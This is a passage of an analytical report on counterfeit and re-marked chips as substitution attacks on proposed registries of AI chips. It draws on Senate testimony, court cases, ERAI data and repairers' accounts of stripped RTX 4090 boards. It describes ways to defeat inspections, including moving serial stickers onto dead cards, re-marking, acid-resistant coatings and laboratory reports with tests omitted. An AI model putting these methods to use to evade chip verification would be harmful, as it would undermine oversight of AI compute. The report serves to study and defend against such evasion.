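# Counterfeit, re-marked and recycled chips as substitution attacks

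## What identifies a chip, and what a substitution is

A counterfeit chip is one sold under a false identity: as new when it is used, as a higher grade than it is, or as the product of a company that never made it. The trade works because buyers rarely look at the silicon inside a chip, circuit board or server. They check the printing or label on the outside against an order or inventory, and accept the goods.

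The same habit now also matters for controlling AI chips. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips, and several proposals for international agreements on AI would have inspectors find and count them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for instance, proposes a registry in which data-centre operators list the AI chips they own and their locations. Inspectors would visit and look for a random sample of the listed chips. They would have the same problem as a buyer, because something in the rack has to show that a chip is the one on the list.

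### From the silicon to the shipping box

An H100, a processor that NVIDIA sells for training and running AI models, is built around a die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. Makers often put a logo and a part number on the die. These marks are part of the pattern that the factory prints on every copy, so they identify the design but don't distinguish one H100 from another. Seeing them requires opening the package (decapsulation), which usually destroys the chip. Even these marks can be forged. In *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits* (2014), a survey of counterfeiting and its detection, Guin, Huang and colleagues mention counterfeiters who remove markings from the die itself.

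A die can also hold an individual number. *Anti-Counterfeit Techniques*, by Guin, Forte and Tehranipoor, describes the electronic chip ID, which the manufacturer writes into one-time memory after fabrication by blowing microscopic fuses with a laser or an electric current. The H100 has a stronger identifier. According to Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100*, a software vendor's reference page, each unit leaves production with its own private cryptographic key in its fuses, and NVIDIA issues a certificate for the matching public key. A working H100 can then prove that it holds a key NVIDIA has certified. Of the identifiers between the die and the shipping box, this key is the closest to the silicon, but anyone who extracted it could make a different chip pass as the original. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says it is unclear how well existing chips protect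 their keys, and judges them likely insecure against the most capable states.

The package is the plastic, ceramic or laminate body that surrounds the die and connects it to the outside. Its surface carries what most people mean by a chip's marking: the maker, part number, grade, a date code for when the factory made it and a lot code for the batch. This marking can be changed without replacing the die. A re-marker removes the original text by chemical or mechanical means, recoats the top to hide the scratches (black topping) and prints new text. A package with a correct marking can also contain the wrong die or no die at all, which X-ray images, one of several laboratory tests, can reveal.

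The packaged processor then goes onto a circuit board with memory and power circuitry. NVIDIA (2023) tells customers to look for the serial number on a bar-coded sticker near the bracket at the back of the card. A powered card also reports a serial number to management software, and NVIDIA's documentation describes this number as unique, immutable and identical to the one printed on the board. The number identifies the board, and the same documentation warns that several processors on one board may share it. The processor has a separate identifier, the UUID, which does not correspond to any physical label on the board, so only a record made while the card was running can link a sticker to a UUID. Gaming cards may not report a serial number at all. A participant in the developer-forum thread *Nvidia gpu serial numbers* looked through output that others had posted online and found that the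 serial number of GeForce cards was always given as "N/A".

A sticker can peel off, and it can also stay on a board after someone has removed the processor and memory chips, so a bar-code scan would still identify the stripped board as the registered card. Reading the serial number electronically is a better check, since a stripped board cannot return one. But the reading reaches the inspector through a driver or the server's management controller (a small computer that monitors the machine), and both run on equipment that belongs to the party under inspection. According to NVIDIA's guide, some servers have no such controller, and some controllers cannot list the cards' serial numbers. These tools are meant for administrators who want to find their own hardware and have no reason to falsify the results. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, raises a similar concern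 about the counters that track an H100's workload, which engineers designed for debugging and which can be manipulated through firmware.

The server has its own serial number on a chassis label, but that number identifies only the metal case. Moving the label to another case transfers the server's identity to that case, and this has been alleged to have happened with AI servers. Some systems also let a card report the serial number of the chassis it sits in, which would link the two, but that field is blank in NVIDIA's sample output for one of its server boards.

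The last identifiers are the box and its papers, which include packing lists, test reports and certificates of conformance. These are the easiest to separate from the silicon because they aren't attached to it. A seller doesn't have to forge them, since genuine documents from one lot can accompany parts from another, as Guin, Forte and Tehranipoor point out. For older parts, the manufacturer may no longer have the records that would expose the mismatch.

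### A matching list and an empty rack

A substitution attack replaces a genuine item with another that carries its identity, so that an identity check still passes. This definition applies whatever the stand-in does, which makes it broader than the usage of MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a catalogue of attack patterns. In *CAPEC-531*, "Hardware Component Substitution" means swapping an approved component for a maliciously altered one, and *CAPEC-522* covers faulty or tampered hardware that someone slips into the distribution channel. Both entries concern harm to the system that receives the stand-in. For a registry of AI chips, where the stand-in can be a lump of metal, the greater worry is that the original is now somewhere else.

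Suppose a data centre declares 100 accelerator cards. The operator moves the stickers from 50 of them to 50 dead cards of the same model, puts the dead cards in the racks and sells the working ones. An inspector picks ten serial numbers at random from the registry and reads the stickers on those cards. All ten match, and all 100 would match even if the operator had swapped and sold every card.

Random sampling normally makes small inspections effective. If the inspector's test never missed a dead card, the operator would escape only if all ten sampled cards were working ones, which has a probability of C(50,10)/C(100,10), or about 1 in 1,700. Even a poor test that recognised a dead card one time in ten would catch the operator in about 40% of inspections. For a large site, the chance of detection is roughly 1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ, where f is the fraction of cards replaced, d is the chance that the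 test exposes a given stand-in, and n is the sample size. Reading a transferred sticker has a d of zero, so the chance of detection is zero however large the sample.

Proposals for chip inspections depend on this step more than they may appear to. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit begins an inspection by confirming that the chip's serial number matches the one the inspector asked for, and takes a match as confirmation that the operator still owns the chip and has not secretly resold it. The inspector then examines the chip for physical tampering. Shavit has in mind numbers that are "often burned into chips", and the inference is reasonable if the number really comes from the silicon, but it fails if the number comes from a label. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) likewise has inspectors choose a random sample of chips by their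 unique identifiers before looking for signs of tampering, so the quality of the sample depends on the quality of the identifier. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists the design of "hard-to-spoof chip IDs" among its unsolved problems.

### Seven kinds of counterfeit

Engineers classify counterfeit chips by how they became counterfeit. Guin, Forte and Tehranipoor distinguish seven classes, which overlap in practice. The right-hand column below shows how the definition of a substitution attack applies to each class.

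| Class | What the buyer receives | Is it a substitution? |
|---|---|---|
| Recycled | A used chip from discarded equipment, offered as new | Yes |
| Re-marked | A chip with a false marking, often that of a higher grade | Yes |
| Overproduced | A surplus chip that a contract factory made and sold without the designer's permission | Only if it takes over the serial number or lot code of an authorised chip |
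| Out-of-specification or defective | A chip that failed the manufacturer's tests | Yes, if it carries the identity of a part that passed |
| Cloned | An unauthorised copy of the design | Yes, if it bears the original maker's name |
| Tampered | A chip with hidden changes, such as a backdoor | Only if it takes the place of the genuine item; altering the genuine item where it sits is a different attack |
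| Falsely documented | A chip with forged or borrowed papers | Only if the papers belong to other parts |

Overproduction differs from the other cases in that an overproduced chip may be physically the same as an authorised one, and no genuine chip has gone missing. It is a danger to a registry because it puts a working chip into existence that is not on any list, and checking the listed chips will not find it.

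Recycled and re-marked parts make up more than 80% of recorded counterfeit incidents, according to the survey by Guin and colleagues. The two categories often overlap, because a used chip usually needs new markings to pass for new. Used chips are cheap and plentiful. Recyclers properly processed only 25% of electronic waste in the United States in 2009, according to Guin, Forte and Tehranipoor. Re-marking adds value by making a commercial-grade part pass for a military-grade one, which sells for more, or by making a mixed collection of chips look like a single production lot.

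US defence law treats a used chip represented as new as counterfeit, even if the named manufacturer made it. In *Public Law 112–81* (2011), the U.S. Congress ordered the Department of Defense to write a definition of counterfeit parts that would include "previously used parts represented as new". The current contract clause, *Contractor Counterfeit Electronic Part Detection and Avoidance System* (2023), classes this as "substitution", along with false identification of a part's grade, serial number, lot number, date code or performance. The clause covers circuit assemblies as well as single chips, so it would include a complete accelerator card. To count as counterfeit, a part must have been knowingly misrepresented. If credible evidence gives only reasonable doubt that a part is authentic, the term is "suspect counterfeit", and an independent laboratory will normally conclude no more than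 that. The department's rewrite of its procurement rules, DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46*, in effect since February 1, 2026, keeps the clause and requires additional inspection and testing whenever a contractor cannot confirm that a part is new.

### Fraud as evidence about AI chips

No one has yet run an international registry of AI chips, so there is no record of anyone cheating one. The closest evidence comes from commercial fraud, which shows what people did with real equipment when money depended on a marking, sometimes against buyers who were looking for fakes. It is stronger evidence that an attack works than that a defence does. If a small trader can forge a label well enough to fool a defence contractor, a government can too, but a label or test that stopped the trader might not stop a government.

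Fraudsters and states have different goals. A fraudster wants a profit, and stops spending on the disguise once the part sells. The disguise has to convince one buyer, often only once, and a failure a year later is the buyer's problem. A state that has diverted accelerators needs the stand-ins to survive repeated visits from specialists who expect deception, and it may be willing to spend more on a disguise than the chip is worth. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes opponents with potentially billions of dollars to spend on defeating verification. Ansari separates commercial, non-state and state adversaries for the same reason, and argues that the standard should be hardware that shows evidence of tampering, as in nuclear inspections, since absolute tamper-proofing is unrealistic. Fraud cases are directly relevant to that standard because they show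 whether people notice the evidence when it is there.

The state's task may be easier than the counterfeiter's in one respect, because a dummy chip in a rack has to work only if the inspector insists on running it. A counterfeiter's customer will install the part and switch it on, so a part that does not work attracts attention.

The other weakness of the fraud record is that it contains only the fraud that somebody noticed. The US defence clause requires a contractor to report a part once the contractor knows or has reason to suspect that it is counterfeit, so a forgery that raises no suspicion goes unreported. The 2014 survey by Guin and colleagues shows that reports of counterfeit parts quadrupled in the years after 2009, which could mean more counterfeits or more people looking for them. The survey also repeats an estimate that around 1% of semiconductor sales are of counterfeit units,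 which a count of detected cases cannot confirm. Even the 80% share of recycled and re-marked parts deserves some suspicion, because the testing standards of the time were aimed mainly at those two classes, and laboratory tests find little wrong with an overproduced chip from the right factory. The cases can establish that a given forgery was possible, sometimes what it cost, and which test exposed it, but not how often forgeries succeed, since nobody knows how many passed.

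## Used chips re-marked as new in military equipment

One of the fullest public records of detected counterfeits comes from the US Senate. In March 2011 its Armed Services Committee, which oversees the Defense Department, announced an investigation into counterfeit parts in military equipment. *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts* (2011) is the transcript of the committee's public hearing that November. The committee's final report, *Inquiry into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense Supply Chain* (2012), followed in May.

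The committee's staff asked some large defence contractors, and some of the companies that test parts for them, to list the suspected counterfeits they had found over two years. AIN's *Senate Inquiry Finds Widespread Counterfeit Components* (2012) gives the years as 2009 and 2010. The companies listed about 1,800 cases covering a million parts. Staff traced about 100 of the cases back from buyer to seller. More than 70% led to China, and nearly all the others led to places known for reselling Chinese parts. Britain and Canada were the most common origins after China, according to AIN.

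The 70% applies to the cases that staff chose to trace, and nothing in the hearing suggests that they chose at random. Senator Carl Levin, the committee's chairman, said that the survey covered only part of the defence industry. Each trace ends with the earliest seller anyone could identify, which may be a trading company rather than the workshop that forged the marking.

### From scrap boards to new chips

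Levin opened the hearing by describing how used chips are made to look new. Much of the raw material is electronic waste shipped from the United States and other countries to cities such as Shantou, in Guangdong province. Workers there take the boards apart by hand, sometimes wash the chips in a river, and leave them on the pavement to dry. They sand off the old marking, sometimes apply a coating called black topping, and print a new marking that can make the chip seem newer, faster or rated for more extreme temperatures than it is. The finished chips go to Shenzhen and other cities, where brokers sell them from market stalls or over the internet.

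Brian Toohey, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, added acid washes and open flames to the list of techniques. He also told the Senate Armed Services Committee that member companies had found factories making blank chips, which are marked only when a customer orders a particular part. A blank chip may not do what the ordered part does.

Counterfeiters forge the date code because buyers use it to reject old stock. Senator John McCain, the committee's senior Republican, read out a *Business Week* article about Guiyu, a scrap-processing town near Shantou. A trader there, Lu Weilong, admitted to the magazine that employees sanded the markings off used commercial chips and relabelled them as military ones. Lu said all the dates were fake, because the boards came from the 1980s and 1990s and customers wanted chips made after 2000.

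Chinese officials refused to let the committee's staff into mainland China, so its account of the workshops relies on witnesses and the press. The most detailed witness was Thomas Sharpe, vice-president of SMT Corporation, a Connecticut company that tests and resells hard-to-find parts. Sharpe (2011), in *Testimony of Thomas Sharpe*, described a visit to Shenzhen and Shantou in July 2008. At the Shenzhen market, an interpreter said that 30–40% of the parts sold by brokers there were counterfeit. Local manufacturers knowingly bought them at a 70% discount and accepted that up to 15% might not work at all. Sellers put cards in the display cases showing how far they had refurbished the chips, but brokers outside China were told that the same kind of goods were new.

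The next day a driver took Sharpe to Shantou. Scrap lay in piles outside buildings across large areas of the town. People were washing chips in a river and drying them on the bank. Others emptied nylon sacks of chips onto the pavement, where women and children sorted them and the monsoon rain rinsed them. Inside the buildings Sharpe saw bins of expensive brand-name chips ready for processing, people re-marking chips, and sales rooms with the finished goods. Some areas did not allow photography, but otherwise nobody hid anything. The people Sharpe spoke to saw the work as a green initiative that reused good parts.

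They were partly right, since many of the chips still worked, but the handling damages them in ways that a quick test can miss. Sharpe told the senators that moisture gets into the package and its layers begin to separate. SMT's staff often see this in counterfeits under an acoustic microscope, which uses sound to detect gaps inside a package.

Sharpe's evidence is limited. When a senator asked, Sharpe told the committee that the percentages came from one local businessman, and the visit lasted two days. SMT's business is selling parts it has inspected, so it also gains when buyers fear uninspected ones. There is better evidence that the trade is open. In *DOD Supply Chain* (2012), GAO, which audits for Congress, reported that none of the 16 parts it had bought undercover was legitimate.

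### Disguises aimed at the inspectors

According to Sharpe, counterfeiters tracked what inspectors did and changed their methods in response. SMT warned the Defense Department and its main contractors about three new processes. The usual check for black topping was to rub the chip with acetone, which dissolves the false coating and exposes the sanded surface. In August 2009 SMT reported a coating that acetone did not affect and that looked just like the manufacturer's finish. In June 2011 it reported a way to remove the marking without needing to recoat the chip, so a solvent test had no coating to dissolve. In November 2011, the day before the hearing, it warned that counterfeiters had learned to remove and recondition the top surface of ceramic packages.

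Sharpe said that the processes were designed to get past the inspections in use at the time. Only the first description names the test that the process defeats, so the purpose of the other two is partly an inference. The dates are when SMT issued its warnings, so the methods must be older. Still, Vivek Kamath of Raytheon, a large defence contractor, described the same pattern to the committee from the buyer's side. He said that by the time the company had worked out how to test for a counterfeit, the counterfeiters had found a way around the test.

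Inspectors can avoid relying on solvent tests of a chip's paint by checking its code against the manufacturer's records. Toohey said that a manufacturer could tell instantly from the codes on a chip whether it was authentic, and that this was practically the only way for customs officers to identify a good fake. Until 2008, the officers sent manufacturers photographs of suspicious chips. They then began to black out the codes in the photographs because the customs agency had reinterpreted the rules, so manufacturers could no longer check them.

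Sharpe agreed that manufacturers should see the codes, but mentioned a chip in SMT's latest warning that had the wrong date code. With a correct one, it would probably have passed even then, because the photograph would have looked right to the manufacturer. Checking the records can reveal a code that never existed, but not a real code on the wrong chip.

### A helicopter filter that had been scrap

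Levin described several of the traced cases at the hearing. These are findings by a committee, not a court, and a company in the chain of sellers may not have known the parts were counterfeit.

The longest chain led to the SH-60B, a Navy helicopter that hunts submarines and ships. Raytheon supplied its night-vision unit, which also aims the helicopter's missiles. The suspect parts were transistors in the unit's filter against electrical interference. They came from Huajie Electronics in Shenzhen, which sold them to Pivotal Electronics, a British distributor. Pivotal sold them to E-Warehouse in California, and E-Warehouse sold them to Thomson Broadcast in Massachusetts. Thomson sent them as electronic scrap, mixed into 72 pounds of surplus stock, to Technology Conservation Group, which both recycles and distributes electronics. The transistors arrived in what looked like their original packaging,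 so the company sold them as new to Texas Spectrum Electronics, which built the filters and sold them to Raytheon.

No test exposed the suspect transistors. Raytheon told the Navy in its *Suspect Counterfeit Parts Notice* (2011) that the filters had passed vibration, electrical and burn-in tests (a burn-in runs a part under stress to bring out early failures). The repaired night-vision units had also passed their acceptance tests. The suspicion came from the committee, which identified the transistors' supplier around July 19, 2011, while tracing sellers. Texas Spectrum told Raytheon on August 15, and Raytheon told the Navy on September 8, about seven weeks after the committee identified the supplier. By then three of the five filters were in repaired units, and one of those units had gone to a ship in the Pacific.

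Raytheon did not recommend replacing the filters at that point, and it was still testing the other two. The Navy had told the committee that a failed filter could disable the night-vision unit, and that the helicopter could not fly missions with Hellfire missiles without that unit. In its letter, Raytheon called the transistors suspect counterfeits but mentioned no laboratory finding against them. If they were counterfeit, they were good enough to pass every test the two companies normally ran, and were identified only from the list of previous owners.

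### A memory chip that two laboratories disagreed about

The chip supply chain for the C-27J, a transport aircraft, was shorter. Hong Dark Electronic Trade in Shenzhen sold chips to Global IC Trading Group in California, which sold them to L-3 Display Systems, a maker of cockpit displays. L-3 Display Systems sold its displays to Alenia Aeronautica, the aircraft's Italian builder. Alenia was a subcontractor to L-3 Integrated Systems, which held the Air Force contract and belonged to the same American corporation as L-3 Display Systems.

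L-3 had one warning before the main case. Chips marked as Lattice parts arrived from the distributor with a test report listing them as authentic. L-3 sent them out to have their leads re-coated with solder, a routine step even for genuine parts, and the workshop had trouble with them. L-3 asked the manufacturer about this and was told that the part was counterfeit. According to *Testimony of Ralph L. DeNino* (DeNino, 2011), by the head of L-3's purchasing, the company notified Alenia on February 2, 2010, and replacements were complete on Air Force aircraft by May.

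The second fake was a Samsung video memory chip. Levin said L-3 found it in November 2010 after a part failed on an aircraft in service. Air & Space Forces Magazine, citing the committee's final report, wrote that the chip's defect rate had more than tripled, to 27%. In DeNino's account, the company noticed anomalies in its standard testing and ordered another laboratory test. An outside laboratory had already examined the chip and passed it as authentic.

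Sharpe's firm, SMT Corp., examined two chips that L-3 had taken off a failed circuit board and judged them "suspect counterfeit" in its *Component Inspection Analysis* (2010). Acetone removed a large amount of black material and uncovered fine scratches in the original surface, though a milder mixture of mineral spirits and alcohol did not. Several dimensions were also wrong, including a package thickness of 2.62 mm, where Samsung's data sheet allowed at most 2.25 mm. But the chips passed an X-ray examination, an analysis of their chemical elements and an inspection of the exposed die, which bore Samsung's logo.

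The printed date code was 0813, which by the usual convention means the 13th week of 2008, while the die bore the date 1993. The gap does not prove when the factory made these chips, because chipmakers often put the year of the design on a die and go on producing it for years. The evidence against the chips is on the outside, as one would expect if they were recycled. Acetone worked on them more than a year after SMT had warned of a coating that resists it, so some counterfeits still carried the older paint.

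According to Levin, the suspect chips were in more than 500 displays by the time they were discovered. The displays were for the C-27J, two other Air Force transports and a Marine helicopter. L-3 Display Systems told Alenia, but Alenia did not tell L-3 Integrated Systems until September 2011, DeNino said. Integrated Systems then told the Air Force, some ten months after the laboratory's finding. The timing may not have been a coincidence, since the Air Force heard the day before committee staff were due to meet it, according to IndustryWeek's *Senate Report Reveals Extent of Chinese Counterfeit Parts in Defense Industry* (2012).

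DeNino told the senators that the counterfeits had not noticeably affected the C-27J, that its failure records showed nothing abnormal, and that L-3 would replace the chips during scheduled maintenance. This is hard to reconcile with a 27% defect rate, unless most of the bad chips failed either before they reached the aircraft or in displays for other aircraft.

L-3 was also slow to ask what else it had bought from the same source. It knew by November 2010 that both fakes, and a third type of part, had come from Hong Dark through Global IC. It had bought 89 of the third part and used three. It quarantined the rest but did not test them until October 2011, when they also proved to be suspect. On October 20, 2011, at the committee's prompting, L-3 asked Global IC for a list of everything it had bought that came from Hong Dark, and received it the next day. There had been nearly 30 shipments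 with more than 28,000 parts, figures also given in Defense Industry Daily's *Suspect Counterfeit*. At least 14,000 of the parts were suspect. IndustryWeek reported that the final report put Hong Dark's total at about 84,000 suspect parts. According to ChinaFile's *China Top Source Counterfeit US Military Electronics*, the Air Force suspended Hong Dark in January 2012.

### A loose chip in a patrol aircraft

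In December 2009, an ice detector failed on an aircraft at Boeing's flight line, and a chip that had fallen out of its socket was rolling around inside. Boeing also fitted this type of detector to the P-8A, a Navy patrol aircraft that it builds from the commercial 737. BAE Systems, which made the detector, found that the loose chip and dozens of others from the same lot were used parts that someone had probably sanded and re-marked. Many had bent leads, the markings were inconsistent, and chips that should have been identical differed in size.

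The chips carried the name of Xilinx, an American chipmaker. An affiliate of A Access Electronics in Shenzhen had sold them to Abacus Technologies in Florida. Abacus sold them to Tandex Test Labs in California, which sold about 300 to BAE. Most of the defects BAE listed were visible.

BAE warned Boeing in January 2010 that the chips were unacceptable for use and recommended replacing them. The Navy did not hear about the problem until August 17, 2011, nineteen months later, and Levin said that Boeing told its customers only after the committee had asked. Dabundo (2011), in *Submitted Statement*, explained the delay on behalf of Boeing's P-8A programme. The warning had gone to Boeing's commercial aircraft division, whose engineers classed the problem as "No Action Required" and decided that the detector could stay in place until it needed repair for another reason. The division's rules did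 not require it to send such decisions to its customer, Boeing's own defence division. The defence division replaced the affected detector on a P-8A test aircraft on October 21, 2011.

Another incident on the P-8A suggests that procedure caused more of the delay than engineering did. In July 2010 Rockwell Collins, a maker of aircraft electronics, reported a suspect part in a radio directly to Boeing's defence division. The division notified the government on July 27 and had removed the radio equipment from both affected aircraft by February 2011.

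Dabundo maintained that the ice detectors posed no safety risk, but Xilinx told the committee that such chips were a significant reliability risk. They might work at first, but nobody could predict how much life they had left. AIN reported that seven of the detectors had gone into commercial 737s.

### One bad chip in a missile lot

In the fourth case, a routine electrical test revealed the problem. In September 2010 the Missile Defense Agency learned of suspect memory chips in the mission computers of THAAD, a missile that shoots down other missiles. Lieutenant General Patrick O'Reilly, the agency's director, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that one chip from a lot bought by a subcontractor had not performed properly. This cast suspicion on the whole lot of about 800. About 50 of the chips had gone into mission computers, one of which had flown in a flight test. The government initially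 paid the $2.74 million repair cost, but O'Reilly said it might recover some of the money through the contractor's performance fee.

O'Reilly did not name the seller, so its identity is not public, and did not say how long before September 2010 the chip had failed its test. The agency had found seven incidents since 2006, and O'Reilly said all the counterfeits affecting it had come through independent distributors, which buy and resell parts without the manufacturer's authorisation.

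The case modestly supports electrical testing, since nobody looked closely at the other chips until one did not work properly. O'Reilly warned that a counterfeit can pass an acceptance test despite damage from its removal from an earlier product, and that this damage may show up only under stress. This matters a great deal for a missile, which has to work once, after years in storage.

### The trader who edited the test reports

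It is seldom clear what the sellers in the Senate cases knew, but Rogelio Vasquez, the owner of PRB Logics in Orange County, California, admitted that he knew what he was selling. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *O.C. Businessman Sentenced to 46 Months in Prison*, Vasquez bought old, used and discarded chips from Chinese suppliers between July 2009 and May 2016. The suppliers had pulled the chips off scrapped boards, sanded away the markings and printed new ones, with false logos and altered date codes, lot codes or countries of origin. Vasquez sometimes gave the instructions for the new markings, and he sold the chips as new products of Xilinx, Intel and Analog Devices.

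According to the plea agreement, Vasquez also told a testing laboratory in China to write two versions of its results. One was accurate, and the other left out the visual inspection and the tests of whether the marking was permanent, which would have shown that the chips were used or re-marked. A fake could therefore arrive with a clean report from a real laboratory. Missing tests are harder to notice than a forged result, unless the buyer knows which tests to expect or orders them independently.

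In August 2012 Vasquez sold counterfeit chips to a defence subcontractor, which supplied them to a larger contractor, and they ended up in a classified weapon system that the Air Force used. Between November 2015 and May 2016 an undercover agent bought 106 counterfeit chips from Vasquez, who was using the name "James Harrison". Vasquez believed that eight of them were for the B-1 bomber.

In January 2019 Vasquez pleaded guilty to wire fraud, two counts of trafficking in counterfeit goods and one of trafficking in counterfeit military goods. The judge imposed 46 months in prison and $144,000 in restitution. Vasquez admitted to trafficking more than 9,000 chips over seven years and agreed to forfeit 169,148 counterfeits that investigators had seized. The seized stock was about 18 times as large as the admitted trade, which suggests that the supply was cheap and that one small company could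 hold a large number of re-marked chips that didn't appear in any count of incidents.

Toohey told the Senate hearing that the case against VisionTech, another seller of counterfeit military chips, had recently led to the first felony conviction for trafficking in counterfeit chips. The U.S. Navy briefing *Navy Counterfeit Basics and Trends* (2020) still presented PRB Logics as the most recent case.

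### What changed in the procurement rules

Levin and McCain wanted a law within weeks, and O'Reilly's agency had a model for one. Since June 2009 it had required its contractors to buy parts from the original manufacturer or an authorised distributor. Contractors needed the agency's permission to buy elsewhere, and had to test those parts. Under new contracts, a company that broke the rule could not charge the government for the repair. The agency had also inspected 51 independent distributors and rated 61% of them moderate or high risk. At the hearing, Levin asked O'Reilly for the text of the contract clause. ERAI, a company that collects reports of suspect parts from the electronics trade, records that the Senate acted three weeks later, on November 29.

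The U.S. Congress responded with section 818 of the defence act for 2012, which gave the Defense Department 180 days to write its new definition of a counterfeit. Contractors had to buy from original manufacturers or their authorised dealers if a part was still available, and from vetted suppliers if it was not. Anyone in the supply chain who found or had reason to suspect a counterfeit had to report it in writing within 60 days. The law also made contractors pay to replace counterfeit parts, whereas the government had paid for the THAAD repair.

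Raytheon would have met the 60-day limit, since it took 24 days to pass on what Texas Spectrum had told it. The delays of ten months in the C-27J case and nineteen months in the P-8A case would have broken the law. A private ruling of "No Action Required" would also no longer excuse a company from reporting, because the duty begins with suspicion, whether or not an engineer thinks the part is dangerous.

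The age of military equipment weakens the rule on authorised sources. DeNino said that weapon systems often stay in use for 25 to 40 years, while defence and civil aerospace together buy less than 1.5% of the world's chips. Manufacturers have little reason to keep making old designs for such a small customer. When the authorised stock runs out, buyers must either redesign the circuit or turn to independent distributors, where the fakes are found. Sharpe therefore asked Congress to pay for more redesigns, and also to ban the export of scrap circuit boards, which supply counterfeiters with chips.

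The law did not quickly put traders like Vasquez out of business. The chips in the classified weapon system changed hands eight months after section 818 became law, before the department had put its main provisions into contracts. Vasquez kept buying until 2016. Such rules apply to the contractor, and a contractor several sales away from the broker still depends on its suppliers to say where a part came from.

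### Whether counterfeits have declined

Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report* lists 748 parts reported to ERAI in 2025, 29.1% fewer than in 2024. SemiMedia's *Suspected counterfeit chip cases rise 25% in 2024, ERAI report shows* (2025) gives the 2024 total as 1,055, the highest since 2015, but that includes 248 fan assemblies that the US government reported in one batch in May. Without the fans, the decline is 7.4%. ERAI's totals for 2022 and 2023 were 768 and 786, so apart from the fans, the number has hardly changed in four years.

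| Year | Parts reported to ERAI | Without the 2024 fan batch |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 768 | 768 |
| 2023 | 786 | 786 |
| 2024 | 1,055 | 807 |
| 2025 | 748 | 748 |

About 515 of ERAI's 748 entries for 2025 were suspected counterfeits. The other 31% were parts that merely failed to meet their specification. Each entry records a reported part rather than a single chip, so it can represent one chip or a warehouse full of them. Incidents in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2010), a US Commerce Department survey, could likewise involve one part or a thousand. The number of fake chips could therefore rise while such a count stayed level or fell.

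Independent distributors sent in 48% of the reports in 2025 and test laboratories 32%. Companies that build finished equipment, including the big defence contractors, sent less than 1%. The Commerce Department found in 2010 that companies mostly kept counterfeit incidents to themselves, or told only their customers and immediate suppliers. In 2011 the Senate committee concluded that the vast majority of suspect cases went unreported (ABC News, 2011, *Senate Homes in on China's Role in Counterfeit Parts Entering DOD's Supply Chain*). The committee's 1,800 cases came to light because its staff asked for them. ERAI promises to keep its sources anonymous, which presumably helps, but a contractor may still prefer to return a bad lot without reporting it.

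The count also depends on the reporting rules and the quality of testing, and the 2025 data suggest that weak testing hides some fakes. Of the suspect counterfeits, 24% had passed an electrical test, only 12% had failed one, and the rest had no reported electrical result. Akhoundov thinks the true share of passes is higher, because people who report a bad part often leave out the tests it passed. For some parts, ERAI received only a failed electrical test result, so it could not class them as suspect counterfeits without further examination, although some probably were.

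In 2025, 60% of the reports concerned obsolete parts and 36% concerned parts still in production, although witnesses at the Senate hearing had mostly described fakes as a problem of obsolete parts. A rule on authorised sources should help most with parts in production, since the buyer could have gone to an authorised dealer, perhaps after a long wait. The wait may be getting longer. At CALCE's *2026 Counterfeit Parts and Materials Symposium at College Park* (2026), a June meeting of a University of Maryland research centre, one panel discussed the return of long delivery times and rationed supply, which tempt buyers into the open market.

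World chip sales rose by about 26% in 2025 while reports fell, although the two had usually moved together in the past. Akhoundov suggests AI as one possible explanation. About 35% of the industry's growth came from high-end AI components, which in Akhoundov's view are harder to counterfeit because they are complex and subject to regulatory controls. That may be true of copying such a chip from scratch, but most of the fakes in the military cases were real chips with a false history, and a complex chip is no harder to sand and re-mark than a simple one. Export controls could even encourage counterfeiting by making a restricted chip worth more to someone who can pass it off as something else. The 2025 list of brands new to ERAI's database includes Supermicro, a maker of AI servers, but gives no details of the part.

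## Graphics cards with swapped, fake or missing processors

Forgers have already sanded and re-marked the processors (GPUs) from gaming graphics cards, and these GPUs are closely related to AI chips. A cooler covers the card's GPU and memory chips, so a buyer sees a model name and serial number but has to undo several screws to see the GPU.

The usual targets are NVIDIA's RTX 4090 and its successor, the RTX 5090, each the company's top gaming card of its generation. Both are also useful for AI, and the United States restricts their export to China.

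### Where the empty boards come from

In November 2023 a user of the Chinese forum Tieba Baidu posted photographs of a factory dismantling RTX 4090s. According to Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090*, workers moved the processor and memory chips to a different board with a slimmer cooler. A gaming card can block four of a computer's expansion slots, while the rebuilt version takes two, so several fit in a server. The leftover boards and coolers went to Chinese second-hand markets, sometimes for less than $50.

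The trade grew quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards* reports that a manager at one factory told the Financial Times it had taken apart more than 4,000 cards in December 2023, up from about 1,000 in November. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards* describes a later video of the same work on RTX 5090s, with robot arms and automated soldering.

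Every conversion leaves behind a genuine board and cooler, usually with the original stickers. *Counterfeit GeForce graphics cards*, from the German technology site heise, says that a fraudster who used these leftovers would not have to forge the stickers and boxes.

The dismantling and the sale of leftovers inside China are documented, but how the boards reach buyers elsewhere is mostly inferred. Tom's Hardware's *Used RTX 4090 from eBay shows up with no GPU chip* states as fact that stripped cards largely come from the Chinese workshops, whereas heise calls the reuse of their leftovers only "conceivable". Neither traces a particular board from workshop to buyer. The card's maker should be able to tell from the serial number where it first shipped the board, but none of the reports mentions anyone asking the maker. A thief with the right equipment can also strip a single card at home.

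Most of the known cases come from repairers who film their work, and a few of them account for many of the cases. Four of the cases below come from one American repairer, Tony of the YouTube channel Northwestrepair. The videos are good evidence that a method exists, because viewers can see the board. They can't show how common it is, because repairers see only cards that have failed and presumably make videos about the most surprising ones.

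### Nothing under the cooler

The simplest substitution is a stripped board under its original cooler. In September 2025 a customer sent an Asus RTX 4090 from eBay to the repair shop Northridge Fix, with a note that none of its outputs displayed a picture. The card looked fine from the outside, but the processor and all the memory were gone. The repairer, Alex, said that such cards arrived all the time. Most sellers offered them cheaply, but some had started asking a normal price to avoid suspicion.

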